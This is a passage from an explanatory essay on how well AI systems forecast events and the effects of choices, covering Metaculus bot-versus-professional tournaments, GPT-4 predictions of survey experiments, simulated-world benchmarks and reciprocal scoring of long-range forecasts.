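The forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of these problems by giving AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions at nearly the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professionals had three days to forecast each of 99 questions and could discuss them. The AI systems, or bots, forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so any luck that helped a bot get chosen did not carry over into the comparison, as it could have in Cassi's ranking on ForecastBench.

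Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores a yes-or-no question as

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. The table adds the latest results, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
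|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals. By summer 2026 the shortfall was about 0.3%, with a p-value of 0.935. The spring result had a 95% interval from −4.9 to 2.4, so even at the lower end the bots were far closer to the professionals than a year before. These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, because they don't require extrapolating from 2024. They also supersede Good Judgment's remark in July that Metaculus's professionals had won every one of these contests by a large margin.

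Individual results are noisier. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together in summer, professionals took the top four places. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), bots held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots. The cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten notes that just two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

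These records come from specialized systems that run many searches and combine several forecasts. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1. In spring, the best bot that combined an off-the-shelf model with a simple search and a standard prompt came 18th of 173. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized ones. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a career is therefore not consulting the system that matched the professionals, though the difference may not last long.

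### Why a forecasting record might carry over to advice

Forecasting records are stronger than records of advice in several ways. They contain hundreds of forecasts, each dated before the event and checked against a public source. ForecastBench counts a missing forecast as 50%, so entrants can't keep hard questions out of their score. A developer can still enter many versions of a system and advertise the luckiest, but anyone can check whether that version does well on the next round of questions.

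Most practical advice also depends on forecasts. Whether Ruth should join the software company depends on how likely it is to survive, how likely her share is to be worth something, and how safe the hospital's funding is. An adviser who badly misjudged these probabilities would give good advice only by luck.

There is some evidence that models' forecasting improves along with their other abilities. Karger and colleagues found that the models whose answers people preferred in side-by-side comparisons also tended to forecast better. The correlation between a model's popularity rating and its Brier score, where lower is better, was −0.68. But people can prefer a bad answer, and newer models may have improved at both tasks for different reasons.

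AI forecasts are also cheap enough for personal use. Alexander asked one system for the probability that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A team of superforecasters would have charged far more and taken weeks. The similar answers are reassuring, though all three forecasters could be wrong in the same way.

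### Where the inference breaks down

The questions resolved so far are short-term. ForecastBench began in 2024, so its first three-year forecasts will resolve in 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034. Ruth wants to know about the next five or ten years, and an AI that is good at predicting the next three months may not be as good at predicting that far ahead.

The questions are also public and precise. Their writers have already decided what to ask, when the answer is due and which source will settle it. When Ruth asks which job she should take, the adviser has to work out which forecasts would help her and find out what only she knows, such as how she got on with her future boss. A system could be excellent at forecasting inflation and still fail to ask her for that information.

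An even larger gap is that few of the questions concern what would follow from a choice. Ruth needs such a forecast for each job. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

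An older result from Karger and colleagues supports this. They asked models about pairs of events, such as the chance that both would happen or that only one would. They had not asked the superforecasters these questions, so they estimated the superforecasters' answers by multiplying their forecasts for the single events, as if the events were independent. Even with this crude method, including the pairs in the benchmark widened the superforecasters' overall lead over the best model from 0.026 to 0.054 (0.076 against 0.130). The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better, but the result shows that skill at forecasting single events doesn't guarantee skill at judging how events are connected.

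Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, as the one for the jobs plan did when officials approved the plan only in good economic conditions. Alexander suggests that AI could deal with this by making a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances, since an AI can easily make a thousand forecasts. For the jobs plan, it would compare results with and without the plan in good conditions, and again in bad ones. This works if the list of circumstances includes everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. He says at least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

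Forecasters with a good record on one subject can also do poorly on another. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI had solved one by November. Good forecasters will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. This bias matters to Ruth because AI progress could determine whether a small software company survives.

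Perfect forecasts would still leave part of her question open. Suppose an AI correctly tells her that she has a 90% chance of still having her job in five years at the hospital and 65% at the software company, where she also has a 20% chance of earning enough from her share to pay off her mortgage. The hospital offers 25 points more security, and the company a 20-point chance of being free of debt. If nothing else matters to her, she should choose the hospital if

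0.25 × value of keeping her job > 0.20 × value of paying off the mortgage,

that is, if keeping her job is worth more than 0.8 times as much to her as paying off the mortgage. Two people with the same forecasts could rightly choose differently. An AI that assumed the wrong values would give one of them bad advice, and its Brier score would be just as good.

Lange's rule was not to defer to an AI on questions outside the domain in which others have validated it. By that standard, a good score on ForecastBench or Metaculus is a reason to trust an AI's probability that interest rates will rise this year, but a much weaker reason to follow its recommendation about a job. This exception is easy to abuse. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which his movement supports, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that such systems were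 not reliable on this question, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his view.

Good Judgment would like future contests to use questions nominated by real decision-makers. For careers, an evaluator could recruit thousands of people who each have two job offers and have an AI forecast, for each offer, whether the person would still be in the job and content with it after two years. This would test forecasts on private questions, where the AI has no market price to copy. But the evaluator could still score only the forecast for the job each person took.

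## Forecasting the effects of actions in experiments and simulated worlds

When people choose their own jobs, an evaluator can check only the forecast for the job each person took. A randomized experiment removes this obstacle for groups, though not for individuals, because it measures the average effect of an option. An evaluator can then compare that effect with a forecaster's earlier prediction.

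Suppose an AI predicts an effect f, the true average effect is τ, and the experiment measures d, which differs from τ only by luck. If s is the standard error of the measurement, the expected squared error of the prediction is

E[(f − d)²] = (f − τ)² + s².

Luck adds the same s² to everyone's score, so on average the forecaster who is closer to the true effect does better. This is more reliable in larger experiments. Suppose career advice raises the success rate from 55% to 60%, and one forecaster predicted a gain of five points while another predicted none. In a trial with 1,530 people per group, the wrong forecaster would rank higher about 8% of the time. With 50 people per group, this would happen about 40% of the time. Evaluators therefore need either large experiments or many small ones.

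### GPT-4 and seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues, several of them at Stanford University, used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments. The experiments measured 469 effects in representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the model is now several generations out of date.

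The economist Steve Bickley explains that Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, along with the message and questions from a real experiment, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer. The predicted effect is the difference between the simulated answers under two messages. The working-paper version of *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, so rescaled predictions could account for 0.85² ≈ 72% of the variation in the effects. Pooled forecasts by people were about as accurate.

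GPT-4 might have read about some of the experiments during training. For unpublished studies, which it could not have seen, the working paper reports a correlation of 0.90. The *Nature* version also reports a high correlation for studies that had not been published or posted before the training data ended. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's accuracy. The unpublished studies were different experiments and may have been easier to predict, so the higher figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 was better at unfamiliar studies.

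GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects were. According to Bickley, its predictions were about twice the real effects. A correlation doesn't pick this up, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, but the squared error does. If a forecaster predicts exactly double the true effect every time, the error is

(2τ − τ)² = τ² = (0 − τ)²,

which is the same as the error of someone who always predicts that nothing works.

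Whether this overestimation matters depends on the decision. A health department choosing between two leaflets that cost the same only needs to know which works better, and GPT-4 was good at that. But if a leaflet is worth printing only when it raises vaccination by three percentage points, and GPT-4 predicts four when the true effect is two, the department wastes its money. It could halve the prediction first, but the right correction for American survey experiments may be wrong for leaflets in a clinic.

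The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. Some of these were field experiments instead of surveys. The correlations were lower, though again about as high as those of pooled experts. The interventions in a megastudy usually share a goal and may have similar effects, which would make them hard for anyone to rank. The lower correlations are still a reason for caution about advice, because people who ask what to do want to change what happens, and survey experiments usually measure only what people say.

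### A hundred projects and 53,298 human forecasts

Like GPT-4, human forecasters have overestimated effects. The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers describe a study before its results are available and invite people to predict the findings. Its users have forecast the effects of cash grants in Iraq, office days for remote workers in Turkey and the Mexican mental health app that Angelucci and colleagues tested. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), by two economists who lead the platform, analyses its first 100 projects, which received 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

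On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects were larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. Specialists may therefore have no advantage in judging whether an AI's advice will work, at least in social science. More confident people tended to be less accurate, which Vivalt (2025) attributes to particular forecasters who are habitually overconfident.

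Averaging helps a great deal. In the earlier *Predicting Experimental Results*, the average forecast of 208 academic experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results of 15 treatments, and 96% of the individual forecasters were less accurate than that average. Suppose every forecaster shares a bias b and also makes a separate error of their own, with variance v. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of

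b² + v/n.

A larger crowd reduces the second term but not the first, which is the shared bias. To reduce that bias, DellaVigna and Vivalt shrink the average forecast towards a more realistic effect. They also give more weight to people with a good record. GPT-4 matched pooled forecasts, which is a higher standard than matching a typical expert. Bickley reports that combined human and GPT-4 forecasts were more accurate than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

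Overestimates also lead researchers to run trials that are too small, as may have happened at Penda Health. A trial designed to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% has only about a 29% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60%.

### Newer models on old findings

Models' ability to forecast experiments has changed quickly before, so results for GPT-4 are a poor guide to what current models can do. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had two models forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, about the same as those of 119 human experts (0.87). The correlation for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, was 0.07.

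There is less evidence about newer models, and it comes from an easier task. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models in May 2026 on 40 published findings about the effects of policies, such as the finding that fining parents who collect their children late from daycare increases lateness. Each model answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%.

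These figures don't measure how well the models would predict the effects of a new policy, since the test deliberately used studies prominent enough to be in their training data. The questions also asked only for the direction of an effect. Fourteen of the 40 were yes-or-no questions, and a model that always answered no would have got at least 13 of them right.

When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 57.1%. A minister who mentions that the department's analysts expect a policy to have no effect may therefore get a different forecast from one who just asks. The test's author attributes the errors to models struggling to override intuition, but the evidence for this is mixed. On questions about the direction of change, the models were right 68% of the time when the finding was obvious and 69% when it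 was counter-intuitive. Asking them to reason step by step helped in both cases, but more with the obvious findings.

Researchers can also train a model on experiments instead of only prompting it, as Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Models trained this way can predict how new participants will behave in familiar tasks, but there is less reason to trust their predictions about unfamiliar interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common practice in which researchers show that an AI's answers resemble human ones in one setting, then use simulated people in place of real ones in a related setting. It calls this approach heuristic because agreement in the first setting does not establish agreement in the second.

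### Vaccination in Ghana and Sweden

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with two completed trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against Covid-19. The Swedish trial randomly assigned individuals to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor. The trial in rural Ghana randomly assigned whole villages to a control group, a health message, a small cash incentive or a larger one. Both trials measured vaccination using administrative records rather than what people said they would do.

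The researchers used GPT-4o and four open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than today's best models. Each model read a description of the trial, a participant and the assigned treatment, and estimated the probability that the participant would get vaccinated. The researchers scored the predictions on 60% of the data, which the models had not seen.

Without training on data from the trial itself, the open-weight models did very badly, misjudging the vaccination rate in some groups by up to 75 percentage points. After training on related experiments and surveys, the four models predicted that the Swedish payment would have an effect of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The effect in the held-out data was 4.7 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but it finished training after the trial's results came out, so its training data may have included them.

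The researchers then trained the open-weight models on a pilot sample, a randomly chosen fifth of each trial. After this training, the models predicted the vaccination rates well, with more than 80% of the predictions in each country falling within sampling error of the real rates. This accuracy alone does not show that the models understood the trials.

But the effect of a treatment is the difference between two rates, and the models had not learned those differences. The table gives each forecast's typical error in the predicted effects, in percentage points. The researchers calculated it by squaring the errors, averaging the squares over the treatments and taking the square root.

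| Forecast of the treatment effects | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, with no AI | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| "No treatment has any effect" | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that luck alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

The third row is easy to reproduce for Ghana. The measured effects were 13.3 points for the small incentive, 11.2 for the larger one and −3.2 for the health message, so someone who predicts zero each time has an error of

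√((13.3² + 11.2² + 3.2²) / 3) ≈ 10.2.

The trials measured the effects so imprecisely that even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have had an error of 3.5 points in Sweden or 14.3 in Ghana (last row). The models' errors therefore don't rule out that they learned something about the treatments.

Stronger evidence comes from how the models copied the pilots' results. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted 1.6 to 2.8. The Ghanaian pilot had only ten or eleven villages per group, and by chance the larger incentive seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points. The models reproduced the pilot's effects in its own villages, which the prompts named, but their predictions for other villages showed little of these effects. They had apparently learned which villages had high vaccination rates instead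 of how the incentives affected vaccination.

A good score for predicting individuals can hide this failure. In Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines, the models trained on the pilot reduced the Brier score by 15–17% compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. A simple regression on four attitude questions did equally well. Knowing the effect of the payment would have improved the score far less. For someone whose chance of vaccination rises by five points, ignoring the payment costs

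0.05² = 0.0025

in expected Brier score. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record of predicting who will get vaccinated while knowing almost nothing about how to persuade more people.

These results are compatible with GPT-4's success in the survey experiments, because most of those involved Americans who read a text and then answered questions about it. A correlation across 70 experiments also measures how well a model distinguishes strong treatments from weak ones in general, but someone planning one campaign in Ghana needs to know about a handful of treatments there. Models much more capable than those in the vaccination study may do better, but the study is a reason not to assume that they will.

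### Replaying a simulated world

Even a large trial gives only a noisy estimate of an effect. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking about simulated worlds, which they can run as often as they like. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench. The researchers run a simulation up to some point, save it, and write a report on its state and history. An AI reads the report and answers questions about what happens next. The researchers then replay the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a flood in 600 of the replays, the true probability is about 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 points.

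They can then score a forecast f against the true probability q instead of against a single outcome. For most yes-or-no questions, the penalty is

(f − q)²,

the part of the expected Brier score that a better forecast could have avoided. This removes nearly all of the luck that makes scores on real events so noisy. Because the worlds are new and private, the AI cannot have read the answers, and nobody has to wait for them.

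Lee and colleagues gave 24 models questions from three simulators.

| Simulator | Worlds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity | 15 cities | Forecasting rare events |
| FreeCiv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization | 8 games, each with five computer-controlled civilizations | Updating a forecast after learning a fact |
| Starsim, a model of how diseases spread | 4 regions of 5,000 simulated people | Forecasting infections after a vaccination campaign |

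The researchers asked for as little reasoning as each model allowed, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

In Micropolis, all the models overestimated the probability of rare events. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less. Some of the overestimation arose because the researchers picked events that turned out to be rare in the replays, and any unsure forecaster would tend to guess too high for those.

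In FreeCiv, the researchers asked models for the probability of an event, revealed a true fact about the period after the save, and asked again. They took the correct answer from the replays in which the fact was also true. This makes the second forecast conditional, since nobody intervenes in the game to make the fact true. When the fact should have made a clear difference, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the fact didn't improve their forecasts.

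Suppose, for illustration, that a civilization has a 40% chance of going to war, and that the revealed fact raises this to 50%. A model that starts at 40% and moves to 80% has moved in the right direction, but its penalty has risen from

(0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01 to (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

The FreeCiv models' initial forecasts were also mostly inaccurate. Their average penalty after learning the fact was 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true probability of each event and ignored the fact would have had a penalty of 0.015, so poor initial forecasts account for much of the error. No model did better than using the average frequency of similar events in the other games as the forecast, which had a penalty of 0.064.

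### A vaccination campaign with and without the vaccine

Starsim is the only one of the three in which Lee and colleagues intervene. The AI gets a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak and forecasts the number of new infections by day 40 and day 60. It also makes these forecasts assuming that 25%, 50% or 90% of people are vaccinated on day 21, with a vaccine that reduces the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The researchers replay the same saved region with and without the campaign, which gives them the counterfactual outcome that no trial can provide.

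The models clearly took the vaccine into account. All 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored it. More capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and a general index of capability. Errors were largest when 25% of people got the vaccine and smallest when 90% did, and the arithmetic of epidemics suggests why. If an infected person would otherwise infect R₀ others, a campaign that reaches a share c of people reduces this to about

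R₀ × (1 − 0.95c).

With 90% coverage, the reproduction number of even the most contagious of the four diseases falls from 3.9 to 0.57, and the outbreak dies out. With 25% coverage, the reproduction number of the least contagious disease falls only from 1.8 to about 1.4, so the outbreak can keep growing, and the forecaster has to work out how far it will spread.

The models were less impressive when there was no vaccine. Only seven of the 24 beat a forecast calculated with standard textbook equations from the information in the report alone. An AI system that can run code could solve those equations itself, so evaluators should test the system with its tools on this kind of problem.

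### What skill in a simulator shows

Models' scores on ForecastBench-Sim had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their scores on real questions in Metaculus's tournaments. However, strong models do better at most things, and once Lee and colleagues controlled for general capability, the remaining correlation was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A good score in the simulated worlds may therefore add little to what a buyer could learn from an ordinary capability ranking.

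The simulator may be more useful for finding particular weaknesses. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues asked models for a level that a quantity had a 75% chance of staying below. If the models were calibrated, outcomes would exceed that level at most 25% of the time. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, they exceeded it 56% of the time, so the models had badly underestimated how much the quantities could grow. The models made the same mistake with historical data on measles in the United States. This single case suggests that developers could use simulated worlds to find and perhaps correct errors that would take years to show up in real forecasts.

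A simulator also fixes in advance much of what a real decision-maker needs to find out. In Starsim, the prompt stipulates that exactly 25%, 50% or 90% of people get the vaccine. In Ghana and Sweden, the question was how to get more people to accept one, and the weaker models that Batistoni and colleagues tested were poor at predicting what would work. A health minister needs to forecast both how many people will accept a vaccine and how that will affect the disease. Skill at the epidemiology is valuable, but it is no evidence of skill at predicting whether villagers will respond to a cash incentive.

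Nobody has a trustworthy simulator for Ruth's choice between the hospital and the software company. Someone could write one, with invented colleagues and an invented market for software, and simulate her next five years a thousand times in each job. But an AI that forecast those results perfectly would have shown only that it understood the programmer's assumptions about careers.

### Predicting how a person will respond

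Most practical advice depends on how other people will react to what the user does. If a user with a job offer asks for a higher salary, the company may agree, refuse or withdraw the offer. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined how researchers test systems meant to predict such reactions. They looked for evaluations in which the researchers or the system chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response. Recorded conversations are not enough, because people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on these recordings could learn that concessions come before agreements without learning whether a concession helps.

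The audit covers 113 works going back to 1999. Nine of them measured a real person's response to a chosen action in their main evaluation, and only two of those nine scored a suitable forecast. One concerned the next step in a tutoring program, and the other concerned people's trust in a robot. Jiang and Wang then checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

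Someone may still have run such a test. The audit covers research on "social world models", and its sample does not include the GPT-4 study of survey experiments, in which researchers assigned the messages and real people answered. Jiang and Wang found both qualifying studies only in a late, targeted search, so they may have missed others. But the GPT-4 study tested predictions of a group's average response, and a negotiator needs to know how one person will respond at a particular point in a conversation.

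One proposed experiment would test whether an AI can judge what a particular move will do in a particular situation. At one point in a negotiation, the AI forecasts the chance that the other person will accept if it offers a concession, and the chance if it repeats its offer with a reason. A coin toss then decides which message it sends, and the researchers compare the forecast for that message with the reply. To pass, the AI has to beat both a forecaster who knows the conversation but not the message and one who knows only how often each message works on average. The same design would suit a careers adviser, who could forecast how an employer will react to each of two requests before a coin toss decides which one the client makes.

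### Better predictions, worse decisions

Even an AI that passed this test might not give better advice. According to Jiang and Wang, in the tutoring study by Travis Mandel and colleagues (2014), using a model that better predicted learners' responses led to choosing a teaching policy with lower reward. The invented figures below show one way this can happen. A tutor can give a student a hint, which leads to success 60% of the time, or a worked example, which leads to success 50% of the time.

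| | Forecast for the hint | Forecast for the example | Average squared error | Choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 0.065 | Hint | 60% |
| Model B | 54% | 56% | 0.0036 | Example | 50% |

Model B's forecasts are far more accurate, but its errors reverse the order of the two options. Model A greatly overestimates both options but still ranks the better one first. GPT-4's predictions for the survey experiments were similar to Model A's, though less extreme. The predicted effects were twice as large as they should have been but usually in the right order.

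Accuracy does limit how much a wrong choice can lose. If neither forecast is wrong by more than e, the option forecast to do better can turn out worse than the other by at most 2e. Model B is six points off each time, so its choice could have been at most 12 points worse than the alternative, and it was ten points worse. But this limit depends on the largest error in the decision at hand, while a track record gives the average error over many questions, most of which may be unrelated to that decision.

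A model can also improve by getting better at predicting things the decision doesn't affect. The Swedish models' better Brier scores would not have helped a health department decide whether to pay people, because the models still underestimated the payment's effect.

Simulated worlds would allow a more direct test of an AI's decisions. An evaluator could give an AI the costs of several vaccination programmes, ask it to choose one instead of forecasting the number of infections, and replay the region 1,000 times under each programme. The gap between the results of the chosen programme and those of the best one would measure the quality of the decision. Lee and colleagues score only the forecasts, but their saved worlds could support this test with few changes.

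## Scoring forecasts whose outcomes come too late

Many people who make forecasts about the year 2100 will not live to see whether they were right. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some questions covered the next few years, and others the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Anyone who wants to know which group to believe needs a way to score their forecasts before 2100.

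Delaying payment until the outcome is known gives forecasters reasons to misreport. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a forecaster estimating the risk that the firm paying her will go bankrupt. She gets paid only if the firm survives, so she does best by reporting zero risk. Rewards for forecasting a global catastrophe have the same flaw.

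Impatience can push forecasts the other way. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study forecasters who get their reward as soon as the event happens. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a war before some deadline, including a 20% chance that it starts early, and values early money 1.5 times as much as late money. Under the Brier score, her best answer is

(0.30 + 0.20 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.20 × 0.5) ≈ 36%.

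Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from a Metaculus tournament that real forecasters respond to this incentive.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good track records into two separate teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for questions like the tournament's.

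Suppose the question is the chance of a particular catastrophe by 2100, and the five members of team B answer 1%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 20%. Their median is 4%. The penalty for each member of team A is the squared difference, in percentage points, between that member's answer and team B's median.

| Member of team A | Real belief | Forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Jo | 10% | 10% | 36 |
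| Kit | 10% | 4% | 0 |

Ida and Jo both report their honest forecasts, but Ida gets a perfect score and Jo gets the worst. Kit agrees with Jo but instead reports a guess of what team B will say. If the true chance is 10%, Jo scored worst despite being the only one to report it.

In general, if M is the other team's median, a forecaster who answers f expects a penalty of

(f − E[M])² + Var(M),

which is smallest when f equals E[M], her expectation of the median. Honesty is therefore her best strategy only if she expects the other team, on average, to arrive at her own estimate. That is reasonable if she thinks its members are careful, unbiased and have seen the same evidence, because her own research is then her best guide to theirs. But if both teams rely on the same faulty study, the method rewards them for repeating its error.

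Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with one another can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all forecast the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always do the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same number, only the third outcome is stable. This is one reason to recruit people who care about their reputations.

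A forecaster who knows something others don't has a reason to leave it out of the forecast. In Lehmann's example, people win by giving a picture the same label as someone else, so a person who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to win by writing "lynx". Karger and colleagues reply that in a big team somebody else will probably know the same fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Karger and colleagues used teams of 12, for which the chance is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Whoever finds the fact must also persuade enough teammates to move the team's median.

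### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they would soon know. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, vaccinations in India and the temperature in New York's Central Park. They randomly assigned each person a way to win one of five $100 prizes. The table gives each group's typical error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average; lower is better. The researchers also recruited 17 superforecasters.

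| Basis for the prize | People | Error of best estimates | Error including the stated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, closeness to the real outcome | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly did better than the lottery. When only people's best estimates were counted, it did about as well as scoring against real outcomes (p = 0.40), but it did slightly worse when the researchers also counted the ranges people gave around their estimates (p = 0.03).

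These figures are medians, and the averages are less conclusive. The average error on best estimates was 0.06 higher with reciprocal scoring than with real outcomes, with a standard error of about 0.07. The true increase in error could therefore be as large as 0.19, which is about the size of the improvement from scoring people on real outcomes instead of entering them in a lottery.

A bigger limitation, as Lehmann points out, is that the participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters rather than one another. They could expect that panel to be close to the truth, and the researchers rewarded it for real accuracy. For a question about 2100, neither team would have that incentive, so the study is much better evidence for predicting a panel that is rewarded for accuracy than for two teams that only predict each other.

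The second test did use two teams, each with a dozen highly accurate forecasters. In summer 2020 they predicted how many Americans would die of Covid-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, and how many would die if nothing changed. These were interventional forecasts because the forecasters had to imagine the government imposing each policy. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both favoured a bundle of compulsory masks, mask production and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save more than 40,000 lives according to their combined forecasts.

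Nobody can check that number, but the forecasts without new policies can be compared with actual deaths. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted these numbers correctly would probably have lost money under reciprocal scoring. The policy ranking may still be roughly right, since a team can underestimate an epidemic and still correctly judge which measures slow it most. Later research also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have little effect. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, but often for less strict versions.

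In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

The method is attractive for practical advice mainly because it can score forecasts for options that nobody takes. Two panels could predict Ruth's contentment at the hospital and at the software company, and every panellist would have a score for both jobs within a week. A high score would show that a panellist had predicted the other panel's forecasts well, but not that those forecasts were right about Ruth.

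Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of rewarding people by comparing their answers with other people's, and found that the evidence for these methods is sparse and generally weak. Many of the methods are so complicated that participants cannot tell how their answers affect their pay. Reciprocal scoring is simpler than most, and Lehmann calls its results very promising, but does not yet recommend using any of these methods in science, policy or business.

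### What has happened since the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
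| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result shows how badly reciprocal scoring can go wrong. A superforecaster who said 2.3% would have had a penalty of

(0.086 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.004

when scored against the specialists' 8.6%, which looks excellent. The Brier score, based on what happened, was (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95, close to the worst possible.

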